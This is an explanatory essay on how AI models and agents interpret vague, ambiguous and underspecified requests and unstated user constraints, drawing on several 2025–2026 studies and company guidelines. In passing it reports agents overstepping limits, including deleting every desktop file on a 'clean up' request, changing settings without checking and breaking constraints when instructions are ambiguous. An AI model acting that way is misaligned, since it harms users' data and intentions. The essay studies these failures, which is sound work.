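GPT-4 judged 97% of the enthusiastic articles more dishonest than their plain counterparts, but that doesn't mean nearly all of them contained a lie. Some pairs of words would pass this test by luck, because one of two texts will often seem slightly worse whatever the question. To check for this, Jones and colleagues tested pairs that people found unexpected but that were chosen without the model's thesaurus. For Llama 3 8B, the predicted effect appeared 48% of the time on average with these pairs, compared with 80% for the clashes. When all three human judges agreed with each other, GPT-4 agreed with them 97% of the time.

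Llama 3 8B is far weaker than current models. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, looked for side effects in larger and newer models, including Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The models rewrote texts on request, and fixed formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Suppose a user wants the difficulty to rise by 0.4 and the formality to stay the same, but the model raises both by 0.3. The *miscalibration* is the 0.1 shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested 0.4, or 0.25. The side-effect score is the movement at right angles to the request, here the 0.3 rise in formality, divided by the total movement of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, which gives about 0.71.

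Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median side-effect score of any model in the comparison, at 0.718. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 to 0.455 between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, but side effects barely shrank. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. It did even worse when asked for harder but less formal writing, perhaps because difficult prose is usually formal too. Telling a model to change nothing else did not solve the problem. Further training a small model on this task cut its total error by more than half, but side effects remained.

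Chang and colleagues defined words of degree themselves, with "slightly" meaning a change below 0.2 and "much" a change above 0.5, so some of the miscalibration may only reflect a different idea of "slightly". *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested ten such words in instructions to Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model. The numbers the model chose differed less from word to word than the author's ranking of the words would suggest. The planned human survey had not yet been done, so it is not known whether people's numbers would differ more.

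Models may also respond differently from one another. Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, added 100 common adjectives to exam questions and measured how each one affected five models' scores. The rankings of the most influential adjectives were almost unrelated between OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 (correlation −0.036). "Academic" raised o3's score but lowered that of GPT-4o-mini, also from OpenAI. The study measured the adjectives' effects on scores rather than what the models took them to mean, and many of the effects were under one percentage point, so noise could account for part of the mismatch. Still, a user who has learned which words work with one model probably can't count on them working with another.

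### Knowing the language and knowing the user

Developers can reduce side effects, and one might expect a good enough model to have none. One could then argue that such a model would not need users to clarify what they mean. A word means whatever speakers of the language use it to mean, and the model has been trained on more of that usage than anyone could read in a lifetime. On this argument, when a user says "messy", the word alone is enough for the model to identify what the user wants.

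The evidence supports the claim about the model's knowledge fairly well. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, and what percentage of men, would find each of 120 online comments toxic. At least 50 women and at least 50 men had already labelled each comment as toxic or not. For women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. It was also more accurate than one person's estimate of what the group would say, and people's estimates tended to be too low. On a second dataset, about whether chatbot conversations were safe, the models' errors grew as the groups became narrower. Switching on a model's step-by-step reasoning sometimes made its estimates worse, apparently because the model began applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say.

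The argument goes wrong at its last step, since what speakers in general mean is an average and the user is one speaker. Amin and colleagues provide the means to make this precise. Let *H* be the variance of people's answers within a group, *b* the model's systematic error in estimating the group's average, and *v* the random variation in its estimates. A model's estimate is then a better guide to the group than one random member's answer whenever

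*b*² + *v* < *H*.

If the system uses the same estimate to predict that one member's answer, the expected squared error is *H* + *b*² + *v*. Better training can bring *b* and *v* down towards zero, but *H* remains. Disagreement among people therefore makes the model look good as a judge of the group, even though it makes the estimate a poor predictor of any one person's answer.

If a camera system labels an act as mischief only when most parents would, its error rate depends on how much parents disagree. It will be wrong for 5% of parents if 95% would call drawing on the wall mischief, and for 45% if only 55% would call feeding peas to the dog mischief.

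People and models can agree on how descriptive words apply and still prefer different things. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a case where 21 models and seven people compared two replies. All seven people found reply A warmer and reply B more direct, and no model that saw a difference disagreed. Yet the models preferred A by 15 to 6, while the people preferred B by 4 to 3. This is a single case with a narrow human majority, and reply A was cut short in the dataset, but it illustrates how models can apply "warm" and "direct" as people do without giving each quality the same weight when choosing a reply.

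### Predicting one person's judgements

A model that has information about the user might do better than the average, but the results of the largest test so far are discouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", which are language models supplied with one person's answers to over 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other matters. In 19 new studies, they compared the twins' answers with those of the real people on 164 measures, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between prediction and answer, as a fraction of the scale's range, so predicting 6 when the person says 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.833.

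| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The same model with age, sex, income and other demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The same model with all 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 that a model gets with no information about the person, and random guesses get 0.629. The main results used GPT-4.1, and replacing it with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help. The personal answers raised the correlation more than the accuracy, because they helped the model put people in order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4. Predicting 3 for both is off by one for each person, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but only the second pair of predictions gets the order right.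 A robot relying on such predictions could rank Marta as stricter than Joe without being able to predict when either of them would want it to stop.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) used data from an existing survey panel and reached a higher correlation, 0.59 at best. Adding detail to basic demographics raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the questions that were hardest to predict without personal information, but by only 2.2 points on the easy ones. The two studies used different questions, so the gap between their correlations does not show which method is better.

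The kind of information about a person may matter more than the amount. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on about 147,000 ratings in which 2,614 people judged how polite, offensive, intimate, safe or positive a text was. For people who were not in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education to the text barely improved predictions. When the training data included a person's ratings of other texts, labelled with an identity number, predictions for that person improved considerably. Demographics also seemed to help for people in the training data, but mainly for those whose combination of traits was unique and therefore identified them. Identity numbers also brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one, especially for texts that raters disagreed about.

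*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi et al., 2026) tested the same idea by putting a few of a person's past judgements in the prompt. Its 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for harmlessness or helpfulness, and could prefer either reply or neither. Models with no information about the annotator correctly predicted 45% of the harmlessness judgements and 50% of the helpfulness judgements, where chance would give 33%. Adding the annotator's past judgements raised this to 48% and 51% on average across all versions tested. The recommended version, which used eight past judgements and the annotator's spoken reasons for them, reached 58% and 56%. Records of what annotators clicked and how long they looked made predictions worse, which suggests that a household robot might not learn its owner's standards just by watching.

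Annotators departed from the majority in a little over a fifth of cases. A perfect predictor of the majority would get all of these wrong. The personalised models got about 36% of them right, so they captured some information about individuals, but not much. Overall, the method did not reliably beat always predicting the annotator's most frequent answer. The easiest people to predict were those close to the consensus, for whom the average would have worked best anyway. He et al. did not have annotators repeat their judgements, so nobody knows how accurate any method could be, and the models they used are now old.

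More personal information can also mislead a system. If it knows Marta is a nurse, for example, it might wrongly conclude that she wants her study disinfected. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people judged whether a fact about a user was relevant to a new request, across 3,973 such pairs. They marked the fact as relevant about 20% of the time, while models did so 40–60% of the time.

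### When the average is good enough

The average works well when nearly everyone agrees. A model that can estimate how many people would call something toxic can probably also estimate how divided parents are about peas and the dog. It could then follow the majority view about drawing on walls and find out what this parent thinks about the peas. Knowing how people generally use a word can't replace the user's own answer, but it helps to identify the judgements on which users are likely to differ.

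How much harm a mistake would do also matters. If 95% of people would put the books back on the shelf, the robot can do so without asking, since an owner in the other 5% can take them down again. But the robot should ask before throwing out a stack of old newspapers, even if 95% of people would throw them out, because the owner may have spent years collecting them.

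## One request with several reasonable interpretations

A robot could use every word exactly as its owner does and still misread a request, because grammar can allow more than one reading. For example, an owner might say, "Throw out the magazines and letters from last year." If "from last year" applies to both, the robot should keep this year's magazines. If it applies only to the letters, the robot should throw out all the magazines, whatever their date.

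### Where the extra readings come from

The request about the magazines is *ambiguous*, which means it has two or more distinct meanings. Its grammar causes the ambiguity, but a single word or abbreviation can also make a request ambiguous. For example, an assistant took "NK" to mean North Korea when the user meant the Night King. An ambiguous request usually has only a few meanings, so anyone who notices the ambiguity can list them.

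Other requests have one meaning but leave out details. "Order more printer paper" gives neither the size nor the quantity. Here it is clear which facts are missing, and the robot can find the size by checking the printer.

A request can also leave its scope unclear, meaning how much it covers and how far the system may go. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in an earlier edition of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, when the user may only have wanted the screenshots moved into a folder. Linguists use the term "scope ambiguity" for something narrower, where the sentence itself has two meanings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example "What activities does each gym offer?", which could be a request for a separate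 list for every gym or for the activities that all the gyms share.

Finally, a request can name a high-level goal without saying how to measure it. If someone asks for a comparison of two companies "with special attention to growth", growth could mean last year's rise in revenue, the rise that analysts expect over five years, or an expected rise adjusted for the risk that it doesn't happen. Decision analysis, the study of how to structure difficult choices, treats choosing a measure as a separate decision, made after choosing the objective. Ralph Keeney and Robin Gregory's 2005 paper *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* is about how to choose a measure well. A safety programme meant to save lives could count deaths prevented or years of life saved, and counting years gives more weight to the young. Whoever picks the measure therefore makes a value judgement, even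 if someone else picked the objective.

One request can have several of these problems at once. "Clear out my old email" doesn't specify whether to delete or archive, or which folders to include, and "old" is vague. It still helps to tell the problems apart, because the user probably knows the missing details but may never have decided on a missing measure.

### What listeners assume about speakers

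People interpret ambiguous sentences all day and rarely notice the ambiguity. To explain how, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people treat conversation as a joint activity. They expect each other to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, to say only what they believe, to be relevant and to be clear. When a remark seems to break one of these expectations, the listener looks for an interpretation that meets it. In Grice's example, a driver standing by a stranded car says it is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the garage were shut, so the driver infers that the passer-by believes it is open.

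The same reasoning narrows down what a request could mean. Suppose the owner asks the robot to tidy the study and adds that the accountant is coming at four. The remark would be pointless if it had no bearing on the job, so the robot can infer that it should finish by four and keep the financial papers within reach. It can also learn from what the owner doesn't mention. An owner who wanted only half the floor cleared would have said so, so the robot can safely take "the floor" to mean all of it.

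Inferences from silence go wrong when the speaker misjudges what the listener knows. The owner doesn't mention the chess game because any visitor would see that it is unfinished. A robot that can't see this may take the owner's silence to mean that the pieces belong in their box. Grice's account also assumes that speakers choose their words with some care. A user who dictates a request while cooking, or types three keywords out of habit, has not considered whether to say "clear out" or "delete", and a system that reads much into the choice may infer a distinction the user didn't intend.

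This kind of reasoning recovers what the speaker meant, so it works only if the speaker meant something specific. A user who asks about growth without having thought about how to measure it has no further intention to recover. Even a cooperative listener can only choose a measure or ask the user to choose one.

### Two agents' ideas of growth

Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, studied what happens when an agent makes that choice. They tested two web research agents, one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the other on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Every prompt asked for a comparison of Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as businesses over the next five years. One version asked for nothing more, while the other two added a sentence asking the agent to give special attention to either "long-term growth potential" or "long-term business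 resilience". Each agent answered each version six times on 12 October 2026, for a total of 36 reports. Sharma and Suchdev then labelled the reports without seeing which agent or prompt had produced them. Both labelled a sample of eight reports, and they agreed on 45 of 48 labels.

When the prompt stated a priority, 21 of the 24 reports focused on it. The other three, all from the growth prompt, gave growth and resilience equal weight, as did all 12 reports written without a stated priority.

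Six of the 12 growth reports named a company with stronger growth prospects. Four came from the OpenAI agent, which considered risk or predictability when judging growth and chose Microsoft every time. The other two came from the Anthropic agent, which judged growth by its pace and chose Alphabet both times.

The agents largely agreed about the companies. Every OpenAI report, whatever the prompt, described Alphabet as having more upside, and one of those that ranked Microsoft higher on growth noted Alphabet's "stronger reported growth acceleration". An Anthropic report that ranked Alphabet higher said that Microsoft "offers more downside protection". Both agents described Microsoft as steadier and Alphabet as faster-growing, and which company they ranked higher depended on which of those qualities they counted towards growth. An editor could check every figure and citation in two such reports,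 find no mistakes, and still not know why they recommend different companies.

On resilience, nine of the 12 reports named a winner, and all nine chose Microsoft. In six of them, the OpenAI agent argued that companies cut advertising in a recession sooner than they cancel business software, which leaves Alphabet more exposed. In the other three, the Anthropic agent relied on Microsoft's credit ratings. Credit ratings assess how likely a company is to repay its debts, so they measure resilience only indirectly, and a user worried about a recession might have wanted a different measure. The agreement may also be largely due to the choice of companies, since Microsoft does well on both measures. If one company had excellent credit but depended on advertising, the two agents could easily have disagreed again.

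A user could not have learned much about these choices from the lists of sources. The OpenAI agent directed 94% of its citations to the same nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings, under all three prompts, and its search terms did not vary detectably with the priority. The Anthropic agent's search terms did vary with the priority. Runs with the same prompt shared 41% of their search words on average, while runs with different prompts shared 33%. But its sources varied so much from run to run (two reports had only 5% in common on average) that any effect of the priority on them was too small to detect. Only the use of credit ratings was easy to trace. In all four Anthropic reports that used them, including one that named no winner, the agent had searched for the ratings, cited a page that contained them and based a judgement on them.

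No agent asked what the priority meant, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Sharma and Suchdev submitted the prompts in batches, with nobody there to answer questions.

The study is also small. It covers one pair of companies, one day and one wording of each priority, and the main contrast rests on six reports. Two other Anthropic reports, written without the growth priority, also ranked Alphabet higher on growth because of its pace. Including those, the split between the agents is four against four, which would happen by chance about once in 35 times if the agent made no difference. However, Sharma and Suchdev chose some of the criteria to track after seeing the reports, and the agents differed in their tools and settings as well as their models. The OpenAI agent opened documents and searched inside them, while the Anthropic agent wrote from search results alone. Sharma and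 Suchdev also didn't ask any users what they would have meant by growth, so the study gives no grounds for calling either reading wrong.

### The likeliest reading and the best action

The reason for not throwing out a stack of old newspapers, even when most owners would, also applies to choosing between readings, and a calculation makes it precise. Suppose a user tells an agent to "clear out my old email", and the agent puts the probability that the user means deletion at 0.6 and archiving at 0.4. Let each outcome have a value to the user on some common scale:

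| | User meant delete (0.6) | User meant archive (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes | 10 | −100 | −34 |
| Agent archives | 6 | 10 | 7.6 |

An action's expected value is the sum of its values under each reading, weighted by the probability of that reading. For deletion, that is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. For archiving, it is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6. The agent should therefore archive the messages, even though the user probably meant to delete them. Wrongly deleting them is the worse mistake because the user can't get them back, while leaving unwanted messages in an archive does little harm.

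To find how confident the agent would have to be before deleting, let *p* be the probability that the user meant deletion. Deleting is better when

10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 6*p* + 10(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 110/114, or about 96.5%. Better knowledge of how people use the phrase "clear out" might raise the agent's estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 without changing what it should do.

Making an action easier to undo can change which action is best. If the mail program keeps deleted messages for a month, a mistaken deletion might be worth 5 instead of −100, since the user can restore the messages with a few clicks. Deleting then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 and narrowly beats archiving. The best action may even be one the user didn't mean under either interpretation. An agent could move the messages to a folder that empties itself after 30 days, and tell the user. If that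 were worth 9 to a user who meant delete and 7 to one who meant archive, its expected value would be 8.2, higher than archiving or permanent deletion. Asking first might do better than any of these, if answering takes the user little effort.

These numbers are invented, and a real agent would have to estimate both the probabilities and the values. Rough estimates would be enough here, because −34 is far below 7.6. The calculation helps less when no option is as safe as archiving. If an agent has to name one company for growth, Microsoft would disappoint a user who wanted fast growth, and Alphabet would disappoint a user who wanted steady growth.

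### Answering several readings at once

A system that produces text can answer more than one interpretation of a request instead of choosing between them. For the growth request, two answers would cover the main disagreement: Alphabet if the user cares only about pace, and Microsoft if they also want to allow for risk. Saparina and Lapata trained a model to respond in roughly this way, listing up to five interpretations of a question with an answer after each.

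In their clearest tests, the model has to translate questions into SQL, a language for searching databases. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should return one query that applies the budget limit to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. A program can run the queries and check the results, so nobody has to judge whether the interpretations are good.

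The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns to favour those that score well. Saparina and Lapata scored responses to ambiguous questions differently from responses to clear ones.

- On an ambiguous question, the score was *recall*, the share of valid answers that the model found. With two valid answers, finding one earned 0.5.
- On a clear question, the score was *precision*, the share of the model's answers that were correct. A correct answer accompanied by two needless alternatives earned only a third.

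The model was trained for both recall and precision because recall alone would have taught it to treat every question as ambiguous, and precision alone would have taught it to give only one answer. The method needs only a list of valid answers for each question, not written interpretations or examples of clarifying questions. The list can come from people who answered the question differently.

On Ambrosia, a set of database questions, the trained model found every valid answer to 74.1% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting did so for 16.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 14.5%, although both are far larger and were instructed to look for several interpretations. The comparison favours the trained model because it had been trained on thousands of similar questions. On a different set of database questions that it had not been trained on, it found every valid answer 49.1%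 of the time, compared with 38.2% for an untrained model with nearly 60 times as many parameters. The benefit of training therefore seems to carry over to other database questions, though the advantage is smaller.

A simpler approach would be to ask an ordinary model the question several times and see whether the answers differ. Saparina and Lapata tried this with the small model they had started from. Ten separate attempts never produced all the valid answers to any ambiguous Ambrosia question, because the model kept using the same interpretation. So an agent giving the same answer every time doesn't show that the request was clear.

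The trained model's main weakness is that it offers too many interpretations. When it answered questions about a passage of text, only 40.7% of its answers to clear questions were correct, so a person asking one would usually have to pick the right answer out of several. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra interpretations are better than a silent wrong guess where safety matters. That is reasonable for a question about medication, but the extra answers would soon annoy someone asking when a film starts.

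Saparina and Lapata also compared listing the readings with asking about them. Listing found every valid answer to 74.1% of ambiguous Ambrosia questions, against 63.4% for the best version that asked. But the test favored listing. A language model played the user and gave every reply it could generate, the system answered each one, and the score depended on how many valid answers this produced in total. A real user has one reading in mind and needs only one answer. They also had not trained any model to ask good questions, and some of the questions missed the point that was unclear. When the untrained model asked its question without first seeing a list of interpretations, coverage was only 8.4%. With the trained model's list, it reached 59.5%. A system that asks questions therefore benefits from working out the possible readings first.

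Listing also quickly becomes impractical as the number of unclear points grows, since three points with three possible interpretations each give 27 possible answers. It also works better for answers than for actions, because the robot can describe both readings of the request about the magazines but can't both keep the magazines and throw them out.

### Searching when only the user knows

In longer tasks, the system first has to notice that there is something to ask. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese. Each question leads through a chain of facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's first award. They made one to three links in each chain unclear, usually by replacing a distinguishing detail with one that several candidates share, which gave 463 unclear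 points in total. At 38% of these points, a description fitted several people or things. Another 23.5% didn't specify which version or date applied, and 11.4% didn't give the standard for a ranking.

The remaining 27% contained a factual error. These descriptions show another limit of Grice's account, in which a listener assumes that speakers say what they believe. These speakers do say what they believe, but they have misremembered. An agent that trusts such a description will look for something that doesn't exist.

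At each step, the agent could search, answer or ask a question. A language model played the user and had a clue for each unclear point, which it gave when the agent asked a useful question. The best of eleven models, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.8%. Tasks averaged about 2.2 unclear points, but the models asked an average of only 0.07 to 0.84 clarifying questions per task. When Tao and colleagues removed the unclear points, accuracy rose by 27 to 40 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*. Poor searching therefore explains only part of the failure.

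Warning the models that questions might be ambiguous helped them notice problems much more than it helped them answer correctly. Across ten models, a combined measure of missed problems and false alarms improved from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse with the warning. Noticing problems and asking useful questions also seem to be separate skills. Qwen3.6 Max almost never asked, but 89.5% of the questions it did ask led to progress.

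The Decoder also reports that models facing an unclear point succeeded 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked the user, 56.5% when they guessed immediately, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. Tao and colleagues interpret the repeated searching as a sign that a model had detected the problem but failed to ask the user. Models may also search more when a point is harder, which could explain the small difference between the two guessing rates. The high rate for asking partly reflects the design, because the simulated user always knew a clue that settled the unclear point. A user who has not decided how to measure growth could not provide such a clue.

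Factual errors were the easiest to notice because the search results contradicted them, while missing criteria were among the hardest. For example, a search for a company's growth returns many relevant figures, but nothing in them indicates that the user hasn't yet chosen a measure of growth.

### Company rules on reading too literally or too freely

OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. OpenAI now organises the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent.

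*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users did not foresee, where its abilities matter most. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that replaces the person's judgement with the model's. For example, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that predicted regret as a decision the user has already made. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the different possibilities if it can, and ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed.

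Some of OpenAI's older rules apply to the email case. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI told models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The expected-value calculation does this with numbers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a principle in September 2025 that agents should minimise irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones, which favours archiving. Mowshowitz reports that the new edition lets users explicitly override the principle on side effects. It also no longer lists misunderstanding a task and making mistakes in carrying it out as separate kinds of risk, a distinction Mowshowitz would have kept.

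In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, so offering only one could be too literal. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. Claude should also consider the purpose behind a request and the standards a user would take for granted, but it should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Waiting for a reply during a long task can take a lot of time, so Anthropic suggests that Claude find ways to ask questions while it keeps working, or make its choices visible and reversible. It also asks Claude to take particular care before doing anything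 destructive.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as built on rules of action and Anthropic's as built on character and virtue, but the two prescribe much the same behaviour on interpretation. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

An AI system that avoids reading requests too literally or too freely can still face many choices. Deleting every file on a desktop clearly goes too far, and adding new arguments to someone's essay is clearly too free. But growth could reasonably be measured by its pace or after adjusting for risk, and neither reading is too literal or too free. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the new Model Spec, that many of its examples have several sufficient reasons for the same answer and so teach little about difficult cases. A more useful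 example would be a request with two sensible readings, no safe fallback and a user who can't clarify it until morning.

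## Constraints that users do not state

A robot can interpret a request correctly and still carry it out in a way its owner would have forbidden. Suppose it correctly infers that the owner wants the study ready for work by Monday. It clears the desk, shelves the books and puts some loose receipts in the recycling. The owner needed those receipts for a tax return but never mentioned them. Keeping them was a *tacit constraint*, a constraint the user holds but has not stated and may not have thought of.

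### Why people leave limits unsaid

Some constraints seem too obvious to mention. People who ask a friend to tidy up don't add "and don't set fire to anything", and adding it would suggest that something like that had happened before. People can also easily overlook a constraint that nobody is breaking, because they seldom ask for what they already have.

Other constraints come from practical know-how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which people can pick out of a crowd without being able to say how. Similarly, an owner who has worked in the study for years can see which papers belong together and when the robot is gripping an old photograph too hard, but probably couldn't write down the rule for grouping the papers or say how hard is too hard.

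Users don't think of the remaining constraints until someone breaks them. An owner may object strongly to finding the books arranged by colour, yet not have thought of this when making the request. The reason a constraint goes unstated affects how the robot can learn it. If asked, the owner could easily state an obvious constraint and might be able to demonstrate know-how. A limit the owner has never considered may emerge only when the robot proposes a plan or shows a result.

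### A list of exceptions that never closes

After losing the receipts, the owner adds "Do not discard the loose receipts" to the request. Next time, the robot keeps every receipt but sorts them by date, which mixes the ones already claimed with the ones still to claim. The owner tells it to leave the piles as they are. It leaves them, but throws away an envelope with the month's mileage written on the back. Each of these rules is too narrow to cover the next case. A broader rule, "Keep anything with writing on it", would save the envelope, but it would also stop the robot from tidying, because the robot would have to keep every catalogue, crisp packet and pizza menu in the room.

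John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, ran into a similar difficulty when he tried to express common sense in logic. To cross a river in a rowing boat, a person needs a boat that doesn't leak, and oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can think of more requirements, and a program that had to confirm them all could almost never conclude that the boat was usable. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

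McCarthy's proposed remedy in *Circumscription* (1996, first published in 1980) was for the program to assume it already has all the relevant facts. It then concludes that the boat will work unless its facts count against that, and withdraws the conclusion if it later learns of a leak. McCarthy described such conclusions as conjectures. A program could act on one immediately or first look for more facts that might change the plan.

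McCarthy's list contains the conditions for an action to work, while the owner's contains the conditions for the result to be acceptable. The robot can find a leak by inspecting the boat, but inspecting a receipt won't show whether the owner has claimed it. In both cases, the robot must eventually assume that it knows of every exception, and it may be wrong.

### Yudkowsky's argument about wishes

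*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) contains the best-known argument that no list of exceptions can be complete. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user, who is in a wheelchair, wants to save an elderly mother from a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user sets it to favour outcomes that put the mother further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies the setting.

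The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Many routes lead to any outcome, and the person making a wish can picture only a few of them.
2. People don't even consider the routes they would find appalling, so a wish feels safer than it is. It would not occur to a human rescuer to blow up the building.
3. Forbidding one bad route leaves others open. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.
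4. People reject a bad route by foreseeing where it leads and judging the result. That judgement draws on many values, including the mother's life, her health, her state of mind and the safety of the family dog, and these do not reduce to a single value.
5. Nobody can predict which of those values they will need to judge the route actually taken.
6. Therefore, a wish is safe only if whatever grants it shares all of the wisher's criteria. In Yudkowsky's words, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

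The first five steps describe the trouble with the receipts quite well. The conclusion is stronger than a request to tidy a room needs, because it is about a device that can take any physically possible route. A robot that can only lift, carry and shelve things needs only the values that those actions can affect. There may still be many of these, and there would be more if the robot could also shred things. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the problem gets worse as wishes become longer-term or wider in range.

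The story also depends on the user setting no limit on the distance. If the user had wished for the mother to be standing across the street, unhurt, in 20 minutes, a rescue by firefighters would have been more likely than an explosion. A better wish can therefore rule out many bad ways of fulfilling it at once, although this one still omits the dog's safety.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a preface to the essay because some readers had taken it as a prediction that advanced AI would struggle to understand human values. He said he had never believed this. He meant that human values take a great deal of information to describe, which affects how much would have to be built into a system's goals. Whether a system cares about the values it understands is a separate problem from elicitation. But if a system understands most human values, its users may not need to list their exceptions.

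### What models already take for granted

A current language model asked how to get someone out of a burning building will not suggest blowing it up, even if the user doesn't rule that out. It learned that constraint in training, along with thousands of others. One could therefore argue that unstated constraints are no longer much of a problem, since users can't list them all but don't need to if the model already knows them.

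This is a good objection to the idea that users must spell everything out, but it would be decisive only if models applied what they know in the middle of a task and also knew about limits specific to one user.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested the first of these with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. Each scenario began with a simple request that had an unstated requirement. The agents could not ask questions, but reviewers checked that an agent could discover the requirement by exploring the phone and that most users would share it. One language model simulated the phone from a written specification, and another compared the agent's actions with a checklist.

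In one scenario, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can share the pair, one earbud each, and listen to a podcast. Connecting the AirPods is not enough:

- In stereo, each earbud carries a different channel, so the agent has to switch the phone to mono for both people to hear everything.
- The balance is set at 0.85, where 0.5 is the centre and 1 is fully right. Whoever has the left earbud would hear very little, so the agent has to move the balance close to the centre.
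- Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again.

In the run that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter present, the agent did all this in eight steps. If it had stopped after the fourth, when the AirPods were connected, it would have fulfilled the literal request but annoyed the two listeners.

The checklist may have missed a tacit constraint. Balance is an accessibility setting, and the user may have moved it to the right because of a hearing problem in one ear. On this simulated phone, each newly connected device inherits the previous one's settings, so the user's own AirPods would be centred when they reconnected. The checklist doesn't require the agent to restore the old value or mention the change, yet Sirdeshmukh and Wetter identify a common fault in agents as changing a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

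The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the requirements per scenario. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 met every requirement in 44.9% of scenarios, but its successor, GPT-5.1, did so in only 20.5%. In 156 runs that met only some requirements, a recurring fault was that agents acted before checking things like the calendar or current settings. This resembles McCarthy's less cautious program, which carries out its plan without looking for more facts.

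The best single model failed about half of the scenarios in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's study, but this doesn't mean that models miss the unstated part of half of all everyday requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter made scenarios harder during drafting until a model failed, and they kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed completely. One would expect to find the constraints that models have thoroughly absorbed in the scenarios discarded because every model passed, so the study can't show how large a share models have absorbed. It does show that models apply this knowledge unreliably, since at least one leading model passed each scenario, including those the best model failed.

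### Broken rules and finished work

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 practical computing tasks, such as compiling a sales report or scheduling a meeting. Each task had seven versions of its instructions. One was complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's instructions and lets it use tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. The agents received no answers if they asked questions.

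| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
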